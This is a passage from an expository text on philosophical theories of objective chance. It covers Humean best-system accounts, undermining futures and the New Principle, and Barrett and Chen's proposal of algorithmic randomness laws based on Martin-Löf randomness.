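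He could not even rule out a credence of zero in twenty heads. Someone might be certain that twenty tosses will include exactly ten heads, and give equal credence to every possible order. Her credences about the twenty tosses are exchangeable and obey the probability axioms, but her credence in twenty heads is zero. She violates the Principal Principle if the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but the principle doesn't apply if there are no chances.

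Loewer agrees that subjectivism makes the principle easy to explain, but finds it unbelievable as an account of chance in physics. Radium's decay rate does not seem to depend on anyone's opinions, and radium was decaying long before people existed.

### The best summary of history

Lewis wanted chances to be objective but to consist of nothing beyond what actually happens. This was part of a broader doctrine he named Humean supervenience after David Hume, who denied necessary connections between events. Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, quotes Lewis's description of the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". On this view, two worlds with exactly the same mosaic cannot have different laws or chances.

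Lewis's best-system account says how the mosaic determines them. Imagine every possible way of summarizing history as a set of axioms. Each summary, or system, must be true in what it says about events, but it may also assign chances. The best system has the best overall balance of three virtues:

- **Simplicity:** how briefly we can state the system in a language whose basic terms refer to fundamental properties.
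- **Strength:** how much the system tells us about what happens, or about the chances in various situations.
- **Fit:** how high a chance the system gives to the actual course of history. A system that does not mention chances counts as fitting perfectly.

The laws are the regularities that follow from the best system, and the chances are whatever it says they are.

Suppose that a world consists of 1,000 tosses and nothing else, and that 503 of them land heads in no obvious pattern. The candidates include the following systems:

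| System | Simplicity | Fit compared with a chance of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all 1,000 results | Very complicated | Perfect |
| Independent tosses, chance of heads 0.6 | Simple | About 220 million times worse |
| Independent tosses, chance of heads 0.503 | Slightly less simple than 1/2 | About 2% better |
| Independent tosses, chance of heads 1/2 | Simple | The same |

The list is too long to be a useful summary. A chance of 0.503 fits slightly better than 1/2, but the improvement is probably too small to justify the extra digits. In the best system, the chance of heads is therefore exactly 1/2, although the frequency is 50.3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes a simpler view of the same kind, on which chances are just frequencies rounded to simple values.

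The length of the history matters as well as the frequency. If a million tosses had the same frequency of 50.3%, a chance of 0.503 would fit about 66 million times better than 1/2, which would probably justify the extra digits. If heads and tails alternated, a system that included that pattern would be simple and perfectly accurate, so the alternation would be a law and chance would not be involved.

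The best-system account also handles cases that are problems for actual frequentism. A simple law relating half-lives to the structure of atomic nuclei could give a half-life to an element with two atoms or none, because the law's place in the best system would depend on how well it summarizes the decay of other elements. Such a law could also assign irrational chances.

Loewer uses fit to explain why these chances should guide belief. A system that gives true propositions high chances is informative, but only to people who let the chances constrain their credences. Someone who ignored the chances would learn nothing about whether to expect rain from a system that gave rain a 90% chance. Choosing the system that fits best therefore means choosing the one most useful to people who follow the Principal Principle.

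This makes the connection between chance and belief less mysterious than it is for propensities. But it does not show that someone who ignores the principle is irrational. Khawaja points out that a simple and informative summary of events does not by itself imply anything about what we *should* believe. Humeans also need a rule of rationality, such as aiming for true beliefs about frequencies.

### Infinite histories and the zero-fit problem

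Fit is harder to define if history never ends. In *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, Elga (2003) considers a world of coin tosses in which 1/10 land heads, scattered haphazardly. If there are 1,000 tosses, a system with a 1/10 chance of heads fits about 10¹⁶⁰ times better than one with a 1/2 chance. But if the tosses go on forever, both systems give every possible sequence, including the actual one, a chance of zero. They therefore fit equally badly, although only the first matches the frequency of heads. Elga calls this the zero-fit problem and credits Hall with pointing it out.

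Infinitesimal chances would give every system a fit above zero, but they wouldn't by themselves determine which system fits best. Many different assignments of infinitesimals agree with a given set of ordinary probabilities to within an infinitesimal, and Elga proves that we can choose one that gives the actual sequence as large or as small an infinitesimal chance as we like. A version of the 1/2 system could therefore fit better than a version of the 1/10 system. We could avoid this by replacing the original series with one whose length is one of Robinson's infinite numbers and calculating fit as in the finite case, but the new series would have a last toss, unlike the original.

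Elga's solution is to measure a system's fit by the chances it gives to truths that we can express simply, rather than by the chance it gives to the complete history. One system fits better than another if it gives mostly higher chances to these truths. In this example, one such truth is "the frequency of heads approaches 1/10". The 1/10 system gives it a chance of 1, and the 1/2 system gives it a chance of 0.

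The proposal builds on work by the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. They call a world random with respect to a set of chances if no simple truth about it has a chance of zero. Elga calls such a world typical. In a world typical of a fair coin, the frequency of heads approaches 1/2, the patterns HTH and THT occur equally often in the long run, and both statements remain true if we delete every other toss. A world of endless heads is not typical, because "every toss lands heads" is a simple truth about it with a chance of zero.

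Elga does not say exactly how to compare two systems when each gives some truths a higher chance than the other does. He hopes that one system will be clearly best by any reasonable method. Lewis's account already relied on a similar hope, since he never said how much simplicity to give up for a given improvement in fit.

### A best system for people like us

Hoefer accepts Elga's idea of fit but objects to Lewis's treatment of laws and chances as a single package. If the best system of laws turned out to be deterministic, Lewis would have to conclude that there are no chances between 0 and 1. Hoefer finds this absurd, because lotteries, card games and diseases clearly involve objective probabilities whatever physicists discover.

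Hoefer therefore proposes a separate best system for chances alone. It can use everyday terms such as "coin" and "train", and its strength depends on how many types of event it covers. Its simplicity depends mainly on how easily people with limited knowledge and abilities can use and test it.

The chances in this system belong to types of situation, such as a well-tossed coin, and do not change with time. If yesterday's coin landed tails, Hoefer would still say that its chance of heads *is* 1/2. Lewis's argument that past events have chances of 0 or 1 fails on this view, because Hoefer counts the result as inadmissible even after the toss.

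Not every frequency is a chance. Hoefer gives the example of a train due at 9:37. If its arrival times vary in a random-looking way, with a pattern that stays stable for months, then the frequency with which it arrives within three minutes of schedule is a chance. But if it is usually late on Fridays and on time on Mondays, and its record is otherwise unstable, the frequency over its whole history would be a poor guide to any particular morning, so Hoefer would not call it a chance.

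A chance can also exist without any frequency. Perhaps nobody has ever built a roulette wheel with 43 slots, but if someone did, each slot would have a 1/43 chance of winning. Hoefer bases this on the symmetry of the wheel and on how similar wheels behave.

Hoefer admits there is no sharp line between chances and mere frequencies. This seems acceptable for trains but is less attractive for radioactive atoms, whose chances do not seem to depend on what people find useful. Surprisingly, on both Hoefer's account and Lewis's, the chance that Anna's coin will land heads depends partly on how other coins land, including coins in distant places and in the future. Hoefer thinks a Humean has to accept this.

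Humean chances are compatible with local runs of luck. Hoefer compares the chances to the shade of a grey wall in a black-and-white photograph. If 40% of the grains are white, a patch of 12 grains may still contain 8 white ones. But if most of the grains in the photograph were white, the wall would be a lighter grey. Similarly, a fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but if nearly all the tosses in history landed heads, the chance of heads would not be 1/2. Yet if the chance of heads is 1/2 and the tosses are independent, even that history has a positive chance of occurring. Humean chances therefore seem to allow a future in which the chance of heads would not be 1/2 after all.

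## How an extreme run can contradict the chances on Humean accounts

In his 1994 article, Lewis illustrated this problem with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of a little over 12 years. Every tritium atom has a small chance of decaying within minutes. So there is a tiny chance that far more tritium atoms will exist in the future than have existed so far, and that all of them will decay within minutes. If that happened, the best summary of all of history would give tritium a much shorter half-life.

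This is an example of an undermining future, one that has some present chance of coming about but would make the present chances different from what they are. On Lewis's view, if all those atoms decayed within minutes, the half-life of tritium would have been short all along; the decays would not change it retroactively. When asking whether such a future could happen, Lewis answered "yes and no", because it has a positive chance but contradicts the truth about the present chances.

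In *What Chance Doesn't Know*, Bhogal and Hicks describe a world in which people toss coins exactly 10 million times and not much else happens. If the chance of heads is 1/2, there is a positive chance that every toss will land heads. But if every toss did, the best system would imply that coins always land heads, and the chance of heads would be 1. They assume that this world contains no dice or roulette wheels, since a system that covered those too might still give heads a chance of 1/2.

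A Humean could avoid undermining futures by saying that present chances depend only on the past. But the first toss in history would have no earlier record to determine its chance. Lewis rejected this option and let the chances depend on the future as well.

### The contradiction

Let F be an undermining future, H the history of the world so far, and T the correct theory of chance. Lewis's second version of the Principal Principle then leads to a contradiction:

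1. F has a positive chance, so P(F) is greater than 0.
2. By the principle, C(F | HT) = P(F), so this credence is also greater than 0.
3. H and F together make up the whole of history. On a Humean account, that history would make a different theory of chance true, so H, F and T cannot all be true.
4. C(F | HT) must therefore be 0.

Lewis called chance the "big bad bug" in his Humean programme. On a Humean account, the theory of chance T rules out any undermining future. One could therefore try to avoid the contradiction by treating T as inadmissible. But the present chances depend on the same pattern of events, so any information about them would be inadmissible too, and the Principal Principle would never apply. Lewis thought our everyday use of chances shows that such information has to be admissible.

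### A world of four tosses

Suppose that the whole of history consists of four coin tosses, and that the chance of heads on each toss is just the frequency of heads. This view of chance, called actual frequentism, is cruder than Lewis's account but easier to calculate with.

| Heads in history | Number of sequences | Chance of heads on each toss | Chance of four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
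| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 81/256 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two of the four tosses land heads, the chance of heads is 1/2 and the chance of four heads is 1/16. According to the Principal Principle, someone who knows that the chance of heads is 1/2 should therefore have a credence of 1/16 in four heads. But four heads would make the chance of heads 1, so she can rule out four heads.

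Of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, only six have exactly two heads: HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH and TTHH. The other ten would undermine a chance of 1/2. Before the first toss, the chance that the chance of heads is 1/2 is therefore 6/16, or 37.5%.

### The New Principle

In 1994, Lewis, Hall and Michael Thau published a solution in three articles in the same volume of a journal. They replaced the old rule, C(A | HT) = P(A), with the New Principle:

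C(A | HT) = P(A | T)

Credence in A should now equal the chance of A *given that T is the correct theory of chance*. An undermining future is incompatible with T, so its chance given T is zero, and the contradiction disappears.

Hall's idea of chance as an expert explains the change. *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* (Ismael 2008) retells an example in which each member of a panel of experts follows a different theory of chance. One of them, Cassandra, follows the correct theory but is not certain that it is correct. If you know that it is, you know something Cassandra does not, so you should ask what probability she would give if she knew it too.

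Suppose the first of the four tosses has landed heads, and you know that the chance of heads is 1/2. Three of the six sequences with two heads are still possible: HHTT, HTHT and HTTH. They are equally probable, and only HHTT has heads on the second toss. Your credence that the second toss will land heads should therefore be 1/3, although the chance is 1/2. As with cards drawn from a deck without replacement, each head makes heads on the next toss less likely.

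The gap almost vanishes in a longer history. If 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads and the first toss is one of them, 499 of the remaining 999 tosses land heads, so your credence in heads on the second toss should be 499/999, or about 49.95%. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* similarly finds that when we know the frequency in a large class of events, the ones we have already observed make no practical difference to our predictions.

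Thau's idea that admissibility comes in degrees explains why the old rule usually works. T contains information about the future, so it is never perfectly admissible. But in the 1,000-toss world it contains almost no information about the next toss, so we can safely treat it as admissible.

How much T reveals also depends on the outcome in question. The chance that the first twenty of the 1,000 tosses all land heads is 1 in 1,048,576. Given that exactly 500 tosses land heads, the probability is only slightly lower, at about 1 in 1.27 million. Although the chance of 501 heads in a row is tiny but positive, the credence in it given T is zero. T is therefore as inadmissible for a run that long as a report that the run did not happen.

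On Lewis's own account, the two rules are even closer, because the best system would round the frequency to a simple value. Suppose the chance of heads in the 1,000-toss world is 1/2 whenever the frequency of heads is from 45% to 55%. The frequency has about a 99.86% chance of being in this range, so conditioning on T changes any probability by at most about 0.14 percentage points.

Lewis regarded the New Principle as a concession, because he still thought that the old principle captured our concept of chance. If it does, nothing in a Humean world perfectly deserves the name "chance", though something comes close enough to explain why we have the concept.

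### Is the New Principle strong enough?

*Bigger, Badder Bugs* (Levinstein and Spencer 2024) argues that the New Principle allows chance to be a terrible guide to life. Suppose there are only two possible histories. In one, it rains on Anna's wedding and the chance of sun is 90%. In the other, it is sunny and the chance of sun is 10%. If Anna gives each history a credence of 1/2, she satisfies the New Principle, because she could tell from the chance of sun which history is actual. But if she wants sun, she should then hope that its chance is low, since it is low only in the sunny history.

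Levinstein and Spencer think an adequate principle should exclude such cases. As a minimum, they propose Simple Trust, the rule that if you learn that the chance of A is *at least* x, your credence in A should be at least x. This rule is weaker than the old principle and does not lead directly to the same contradiction.

But Humean chances can violate Simple Trust too. Levinstein and Spencer give an example with six tosses, though four are enough. Let A be the proposition that the tosses land HTTT or HHHT. If the chance of heads is 1/2, the chance of A is 2/16, or 12.5%. If the chance of heads is 1/4 or 3/4, the chance of A is 30/256, or about 11.7%. The chance of A is therefore at least 12% only if exactly two tosses land heads. A is false in that case, so learning that the chance of A is at least 12% would rule A out.

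Levinstein and Spencer also consider a stronger rule, on which it is always rational to leave a decision to the chances. They prove, under some fairly weak assumptions, that if this rule holds in long enough series of tosses, independent tosses with a constant chance of heads must have a chance of exactly 1/2, except perhaps when they all land the same way. No coin could then have a constant 1/4 chance of heads, which is hard to accept. The proof covers only worlds consisting of a fixed, finite number of tosses, so Humeans may be better able to avoid this result in a world like ours. But Levinstein and Spencer expect the problem to get worse in more complex worlds.

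*The New Principle* (2006) raises a different problem, about the boundaries between chances. Suppose the chance of heads in a 1,000-toss world is 1/2 if at least 450 tosses land heads, and 0.4 if slightly fewer do. Replacing a tail with a head in a particular sequence makes no difference to its credibility just above the boundary, where heads and tails are equally probable, but just below it the sequence becomes only two thirds as credible, because 0.4/0.6 is 2/3. Every reasonable person's credences would have to change abruptly at the same point. If the best-system account leaves the location of the boundary vague, it will also be vague which credences are reasonable. These seem to be real drawbacks of the principle, though they probably wouldn't affect anyone's predictions about actual coins.

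We could instead keep the old principle and redefine the chance of A as P(A | T) rather than P(A). Credence should then equal chance exactly, as Lewis originally wanted. Frank Arntzenius and Hall pointed this out in 2003, but concluded that these substitutes behave too strangely to be chances. In the four-toss world, for example, the substitute chance of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after the first head, even though the coin itself hasn't changed. They inferred that our concept of chance involves much more than its connection with credence.

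Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, also rejects Lewis's solution, arguing that Lewis misdiagnosed where the problem with undermining lies.

### Was there ever a contradiction?

In *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, Vranas (2002) argues that the original argument is invalid. Lewis claimed only that chances depend on the pattern of events in worlds *like ours*. He allowed that other worlds might contain further basic features that affect the chances. In such a world, a coin could have a 1/2 chance of heads and land heads every time. F, H and T are therefore not strictly incompatible, and step 3 fails. Vranas examines many ways to repair the argument and concludes that none works.

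This reply works only if Humeanism can hold in some possible worlds and not others. Briggs, whose thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* opens with a chapter on the problem, has argued that Humeanism must hold in every possible world if it is true at all, and Levinstein and Spencer agree. If they are right, F, H and T are incompatible after all.

Vranas also argues that Lewis's original rule about a single chance can be kept even if the second version must be rejected. The four-toss world gives this some support. Before any tosses, someone who knows only that the chance of heads is 1/2 should have a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads on the second toss, because three of the six sequences with two heads come up heads on that toss. The old rule and the New Principle give the same answer here and differ only once she also knows how the first toss landed.

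In *Undermining Undermined*, John Roberts defends Humeanism without revising the concept of chance, even if Humeanism is a necessary truth. As Ismael explains Roberts's position, the old principle leads to a contradiction only for someone who is certain of a complete theory of chance. Nobody who learns about the world only from its past will ever have that certainty. Similarly, a driver can obey the rule "follow the flow of traffic and never speed" as long as traffic stays within the speed limit.

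Ismael develops this idea into the General Recipe. On this recipe, we should average the chances given by all the theories we have not ruled out, weighting each theory by our credence in it, rather than ask what to believe given that T is true. Lewis's fourth question about the coin uses the same kind of average. The recipe doesn't require certainty about any theory, so a Humean can follow it even though she is uncertain about the future events that help make a theory true.

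The recipe has an odd result if we apply it to complete histories. In the four-toss world, let c₀ to c₄ be someone's credences that there will be zero to four heads. Her credence in four heads is c₄, so according to the recipe,

c₄ = (c₁ × 1/256) + (c₂ × 1/16) + (c₃ × 81/256) + c₄.

This is possible only if c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all zero. She would have to be certain that all four tosses will land the same way.

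Ismael can avoid this result by denying that theories of chance apply to complete histories. A theory can assign a chance to four heads in a row without assigning a chance to the tosses ending there. As long as more tosses might follow, four heads do not contradict a chance of 1/2. This fits how physicists use quantum mechanics, which gives chances for the results of measurements but not for how many measurements there will ever be. But someone who knows how many tosses history will contain cannot use the recipe.

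Bhogal and Hicks object to Ismael's claim that we could never rationally believe a particular theory of chance. Unless we are sceptics about learning from experience, they say, observing the past should sometimes justify such a belief, despite some risk of error. Ismael could reply that we can believe a theory without being certain of it, and that the contradiction arises only if we are certain.

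*Chance Debugged* (2021) suggests making chance relative to a perspective, which is the set of facts an ideal observer at a particular point in space and time could have as evidence. The same future event can then have different chances from different perspectives, which is supposed to remove the contradiction.

### The basic chance principle

Even if the New Principle removes the contradiction in our credences, a Humean still has to explain how something can have a positive chance and yet be incompatible with the chances. Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter (1993), in *The Big Bad Bug*, turned this into an objection with what they called the basic chance principle. If A has a positive chance at a certain time, they held, there must be a possible world where

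- A is true,
- history up to that time is the same as in the actual world, and
- the chance of A at that time is also the same.

The principle expresses the idea that a chancy event could go either way. If an atom has some chance of decaying in the next minute, it should be possible for it to have that same chance and decay. Schaffer's principle about possibility, which came up in connection with determinism, is slightly stronger because it also requires the laws to be the same.

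The four-toss world violates the basic chance principle. When two of the four tosses land heads, the chance of four heads is 1/16, but no possible world has both four heads and a 1/16 chance of four heads. The New Principle is a rule about credence, so it does not solve this problem about possibility.

Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter also held that the chance of A, given that the chance of A is x, should be x. Lewis, Thau and Hall's solution violates this principle too. They have to say that the chance of four heads, given that the chance of four heads is 1/16, is 0.

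Bhogal and Hicks think physicists would have no reason to build such a theory. Quantum mechanics gives chances for the results of physical processes, not for claims about which theory of chance is correct. Under the proposal, how a theory applies to an isolated coin would also depend on whether anything else exists. Ten million heads would be possible as part of a longer history but impossible, given the theory, as the whole of it. Physicists normally assume that a theory applies in the same way to a small system and to the universe.

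Their alternative is to recognize more possibilities. They call a world *scientifically possible* if it has some possible set of laws and its events are consistent with those laws. Physicists who study Newton's laws consider a universe that contains a single particle, even though the best summary of that universe would be much simpler than Newton's laws. In the same way, a world where a fair coin lands heads on all 10 million tosses is scientifically possible. If Humeanism is true, that world is not *metaphysically possible*, because a coin with that history could not be fair. Humeans can accept the basic chance principle if it is about scientific possibility.

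Bhogal and Hicks keep the New Principle but explain the zero credence differently. Someone who knows that the coin is fair and is certain of Humeanism can infer that not every toss will land heads. She should then set her credence in all heads to the chance of all heads given that not every toss lands heads, which is zero on any theory. This explanation does not require the physical theory to assign a chance to its own truth.

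This seems a better account of how scientists use chances, though it asks Humeans to accept worlds where Humeanism is false. Bhogal and Hicks admit that many philosophers will object to "impossible worlds". A critic could also say that a fair coin landing heads on every toss in history should be possible in the fullest sense, not just as a model of a theory.

Gordon Belot argued in 2016 that undermining creates a further difficulty for accounts that reduce chances to patterns of events. Bhogal and Hicks read the argument as implying that a Humean must give a run of all heads a chance of zero, so that tosses we considered independent would not be independent. Hoefer (2018) replies that Belot has found no new difficulty.

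Undermining does not arise in Everett's many-worlds theory. As Saunders explains, the events in a single branch do not determine the chances there, so a branch where every measurement gives "up" has the same chances as the other branches.

### In what sense an extreme run could happen

All of these views allow a fair coin tossed many thousands of times to land heads twenty times in a row. They differ on whether every toss in a long but finite history could land heads while the chance of heads is 1/2.

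| View | Could every toss land heads? | Credence in all heads, given a chance of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Propensities or primitive chances | Yes | Positive |
| Lewis, with the New Principle | No, although it has a positive chance | Zero |
| Vranas | Yes, but only in a world unlike ours | Can be positive |
| Ismael | Yes, if more tosses might follow, but not as a complete history | No one is ever certain that the chance is 1/2 |
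| Bhogal and Hicks | Scientifically yes, metaphysically no | Zero for someone certain of Humeanism |
| Everett's many worlds | Yes, in a branch with a very small weight | Positive |

On Lewis's view, a chance of 1/2 therefore rules out complete histories in which the frequency of heads is too far from 1/2, although not in the way a law that forbade certain sequences would. Anyone who learns that the chance is 1/2 learns that these histories will not happen. Schwarz notes in *Undermining and confirmation* that undermining comes in degrees, and all heads is an extreme case because it directly refutes the hypothesis that the chance is 1/2.

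Even so, a Humean who is unsure of the chance should not give zero credence to all heads. In the four-toss world, four heads would be compatible with a chance of 1. If Ben has a credence of 1% that the chance of heads is 1, his credence in four heads should also be 1%. By Lewis's standard of reasonableness, he should start with nonzero credence in every possible history, including one in which the coin always lands heads. But if Lewis is right, he cannot consistently believe both that this will happen and that the coin is fair.

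## Laws that forbid some infinite sequences

On Lewis's account, a fair coin could not land heads on every toss in history, because such a coin would not have been fair. A more direct way to exclude endless heads is to propose a law of nature that forbids it. Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, whose accepted version dates from 2025, do this for an imaginary world that consists of an endless series of coin tosses. They compare two laws:

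- **The standard law:** each toss is independent and has a 1/2 chance of landing heads.
- **The randomness law:** the whole sequence of results is random, with heads and tails equally frequent in the long run.

The standard law permits every infinite sequence of tosses, including endless heads and sequences in which a quarter of the tosses land heads, even though these have a chance of zero. A law with a 1/4 chance of heads permits exactly the same sequences. In Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, changing the strength of gravity changes which motions are possible. The randomness law is like Newton's in that it is a constraining law, which permits some whole histories and forbids the rest.

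### Martin-Löf randomness

"Random" here describes the sequence of results, not the process that produces it. Barrett and Chen use Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition, which has three equivalent forms.

The first concerns compression. A short computer program can print a million heads, but for most sequences of a million tosses, no program is much shorter than a list of the results. Let K be the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that prints the first n results. (The programs must be in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another.) The infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if there is a fixed number c such that

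K ≥ n − c for every n.

In other words, no program saves more than c digits on any beginning of the sequence. This fixed limit excludes, for example, a sequence that repeats 1,000 heads, 1,000 tails and 1,000 irregular results, with new irregular results each time. Half its tosses land heads, and no program can print the whole sequence. But a program can save about 2,000 digits in every 3,000, so the saving grows without limit and the sequence is not random.

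The second form uses statistical tests. For each whole number n, a test lists beginnings such that the probability that a sequence starts with one of them is at most (1/2)ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it starts with one of the beginnings listed for n. For example, one test lists only a run of n heads for each n, and the only sequence that fails it is endless heads. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test whose lists a computer program could generate. Without the restriction to programs, no sequence would be random, since each would fail a test that listed its own beginnings. But there are only countably many programs, so the sequences that fail at least one of the permitted tests have total probability zero.

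In the third form, a gambler bets at fair odds on each toss and may never go into debt. The sequence is random if she cannot win an unlimited amount with any strategy whose winnings a program can calculate, or at least approximate ever more closely from below.

The sequence HTHTHT… has the right frequency of heads but fails on all three counts. A short program can print any length of it. A test can list its first n results for each n. A gambler who stakes everything on heads, then on tails, and so on, doubles her money with every toss. Endless heads fails for the same reasons, as does every other sequence that a program could generate. Many sequences that no program could generate also fail, such as one in which every second toss lands heads and the others are irregular.

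### From von Mises to Martin-Löf

In 1919, Richard von Mises defined probability as the limiting frequency in what he called a collective. This is an infinite sequence in which the frequency of heads approaches a limit, and approaches the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could select without knowing the results in advance. HTHTHT… is not a collective, because a gambler who bets only after tails will always see heads.

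Von Mises did not specify which ways of selecting tosses to allow. If every list of toss numbers is allowed, one list picks out exactly the tosses that land heads, so no sequence with a frequency of 1/2 qualifies as a collective. Abraham Wald showed in 1937 that collectives exist if we allow only countably many selection rules, and Alonzo Church proposed in 1940 allowing only rules that a program could follow.

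Jean Ville had already found a deeper problem in 1939. He proved that for any countable set of selection rules, some sequence satisfies all of them even though tails never takes the lead. With a fair coin, heads and tails almost surely each take the lead infinitely many times. A gambler who bet one euro on heads every time would never be behind on Ville's sequence, so it hardly seems random. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Martin-Löf solved this by requiring a sequence to pass every computable test at once. This excludes Ville's sequences, but it also abandons von Mises's aim of defining probability by frequency, because the tests use probabilities we must specify beforehand.

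### Finite runs are still possible

The randomness law restricts only the infinite tail of the sequence. Shen (2015) points out in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that a random sequence remains random if we add any finite series of results to the front. A permitted sequence can therefore begin with a million heads. The fixed number c just has to be large enough, in this case nearly a million. Barrett and Chen acknowledge that someone could accept the law and still consistently believe that the next ten tosses will all land heads.

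According to Shen, every finite series of results also appears infinitely many times in every random sequence. So the randomness law guarantees that the coin will eventually land heads a million times in a row, while the standard law makes this only almost certain. The randomness law gives Ben no reason to lower his credence in any finite run. His credence in endless heads should be zero under either law if chances are ordinary real numbers, but only the randomness law makes endless heads impossible.

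### Learning the law from evidence

Barrett and Chen argue that their randomness law is easier to discover than the standard law. If the standard law were true and the coin happened to land heads forever, nobody could find evidence for the law. Investigators usually set this possibility aside as too unlikely, relying on something like the Principal Principle or Cournot's principle. The randomness law rules it out, because the frequency of heads approaches 1/2 in every world the law allows. An investigator who takes the law seriously from the start is therefore sure to learn it in the limit.

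This advantage holds only in the limit, which no one ever reaches. Every finite record, even one of all heads, is compatible with the randomness law. To learn anything from 1,000 tosses, an investigator needs credences that make misleading beginnings improbable, and the law alone does not provide them. Barrett and Chen further assume that her credences do not depend on the order of the results. An investigator who accepts the standard law would also learn it in the limit, with probability 1. The randomness law makes this certain, but only for someone who could watch forever.

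### Undermining and fit

The randomness law is also supposed to help Humeans. Barrett and Chen argue that a history that would undermine the chances has the wrong frequency or follows a simple pattern, so the randomness law forbids it. If undermining histories are impossible, they cannot lead to a contradiction, and the old Principal Principle needs no amendment.

But the contradiction required an undermining future with a *positive* chance. In an endless series of tosses, the sequences the law forbids together have zero chance, so the law seems to solve a problem that arises there only if we use infinitesimal chances. In a world of four tosses, or 10 million, undermining histories have positive chances, but a law about infinite sequences does not exclude them.

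We could try to write a similar law for finite histories. According to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), Kolmogorov thought that von Mises's approach could not be cleanly applied to the real world, and he later developed a theory of randomness for finite sequences based on their complexity. Following him, we might forbid any sequence of 1,000 tosses that a program could shorten by at least 20 digits. This law would exclude at most one sequence in 1,048,576, but it would exclude the sequence of all heads.

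Such a law has three drawbacks:

- The limit of 20 digits is arbitrary, and so is the choice of programming language.
- If the tosses are independent and fair, all heads still has a positive chance, so the conflict with the Principal Principle returns.
- The law must sometimes dictate the result of a toss. Suppose we follow a forbidden sequence from its first toss to its last. At the start, some permitted sequence is still possible, and at the end none is. So there must be a toss where one result would leave no permitted way to continue, and the law would force the other result.

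The infinite version never forces a toss, because every finite beginning has a permitted continuation.

The claim about fit is more convincing. In Elga's endless world, a standard law that gives heads a 1/10 chance fits as badly as one that gives heads a 1/2 chance. Martin-Löf's definition extends to biased coins, so we can replace each law with a randomness law. No sequence can satisfy both randomness laws, because they require different frequencies of heads. A Humean can then choose between them without measuring fit.

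This approach works only for infinite histories, and only for laws that differ about the long run. Suppose one law gives the first toss a 90% chance of heads and every later toss a 50% chance, while another gives every toss a 50% chance. Changing the odds on that one toss changes the probability of any set of sequences by at most a factor of five, so the same sequences pass all the tests, and the two corresponding randomness laws permit exactly the same histories. A Humean could prefer the second for its simplicity, but neither law, understood only as a constraint, implies anything about the chance of heads on the first toss, which is the kind of single-case chance Lewis wanted to explain.

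### Dependence among infinitely many tosses

Under the randomness law, the tosses are not completely independent. The law allows each even-numbered toss to match the toss before it for the first million pairs, but not for every pair, since a gambler could exploit that pattern, though no particular pair has to differ. Barrett and Chen emphasize that any two finite blocks of tosses remain independent and that no one could detect or exploit the dependence.

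Hájek and others had raised a similar objection to theories that define propensities by their long-run results. If the coin produces its results one at a time, and each toss can land heads regardless of earlier results, it is hard to see what would prevent endless heads. Barrett and Chen consider a version of their law in which a modified kind of chance generates the results, but they prefer to treat the law as a constraint on the whole history. They compare it to Einstein's equations for general relativity, which constrain the whole of spacetime instead of producing it step by step.

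This answer is coherent, but it will probably not satisfy anyone who thinks of chance as a tendency of the coin. *Laws of Physics* (2023) finds the proposal attractive because it treats probabilistic laws as constraints like any others, but calls probabilistic laws a difficult problem on every account of what laws are.

### Which kind of randomness?

One alternative to Martin-Löf's definition is Claus-Peter Schnorr's weaker one, which uses only tests where a program can also calculate the exact probability of the listed beginnings. Since there are fewer such tests, more sequences pass them all. A law based on Schnorr's definition would permit some worlds that the Martin-Löf version forbids, but no finite record could show which law was true.

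Barrett and Chen choose Martin-Löf's definition partly because its three forms are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, citing Christopher Porter's argument that different mathematical problems determine different sets of typical sequences, and that no single definition captures them all.

Barrett and Chen suggest that their law could be any of the versions that computation cannot tell apart. This is awkward, because one of their objections to standard laws was that evidence might never reveal which one is true. They acknowledge that their proposal removes one problem of this kind and exposes others. They say a law of nature should depend on what programs can compute because computability gives us the best available account of what it means to lack a pattern, and that a better account might lead to a different law.

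### Laws about actual frequencies

Another proposal, nomic frequentism, applies to finite histories too. In *Laws About Frequencies?*, Roberts (2012) suggests that probabilistic laws in science are about actual frequencies across the whole of history, not chances. For example, a law might require the frequency of heads in N tosses to be within 1/(2N) of one half. Exactly half the tosses must then land heads if N is even, and the numbers of heads and tails must differ by one if N is odd.

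In a world with only four tosses, this law requires two heads. If two of the first three tosses land heads, the last must land tails, even if the first three happened much earlier and in another galaxy. Roberts admits that this looks strange but replies that nobody could use it to send a signal, because nobody can control how the tosses land. The first three results determine the fourth only if the universe contains no other tosses.

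This law forbids far more than the randomness law. In a world of 1,000 tosses it requires exactly 500 heads, which independent tosses of a fair coin would produce only about 2.5% of the time, so it excludes ordinary variation as well as extreme runs. A run of twenty heads is possible only if there are at least 39 tosses. But the law allows heads and tails to alternate forever, which Barrett and Chen consider a defect because such a pattern would be evidence of a deterministic law.

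Roberts offers the formula only as one possible form of a law about frequencies. A law with a wider margin would allow ordinary variation. But if it still excluded all heads in a history of fixed length, it would determine the result of a toss in some cases, as the finite version of the randomness law does.

### Random starting positions in Bohmian mechanics

Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, apply the idea to Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether its probability distribution over the particles' initial positions is a law, a definition of typicality, or advice about credence. Barrett and colleagues replace it with a constraining law that requires the actual initial arrangement to be Martin-Löf random relative to the distribution.

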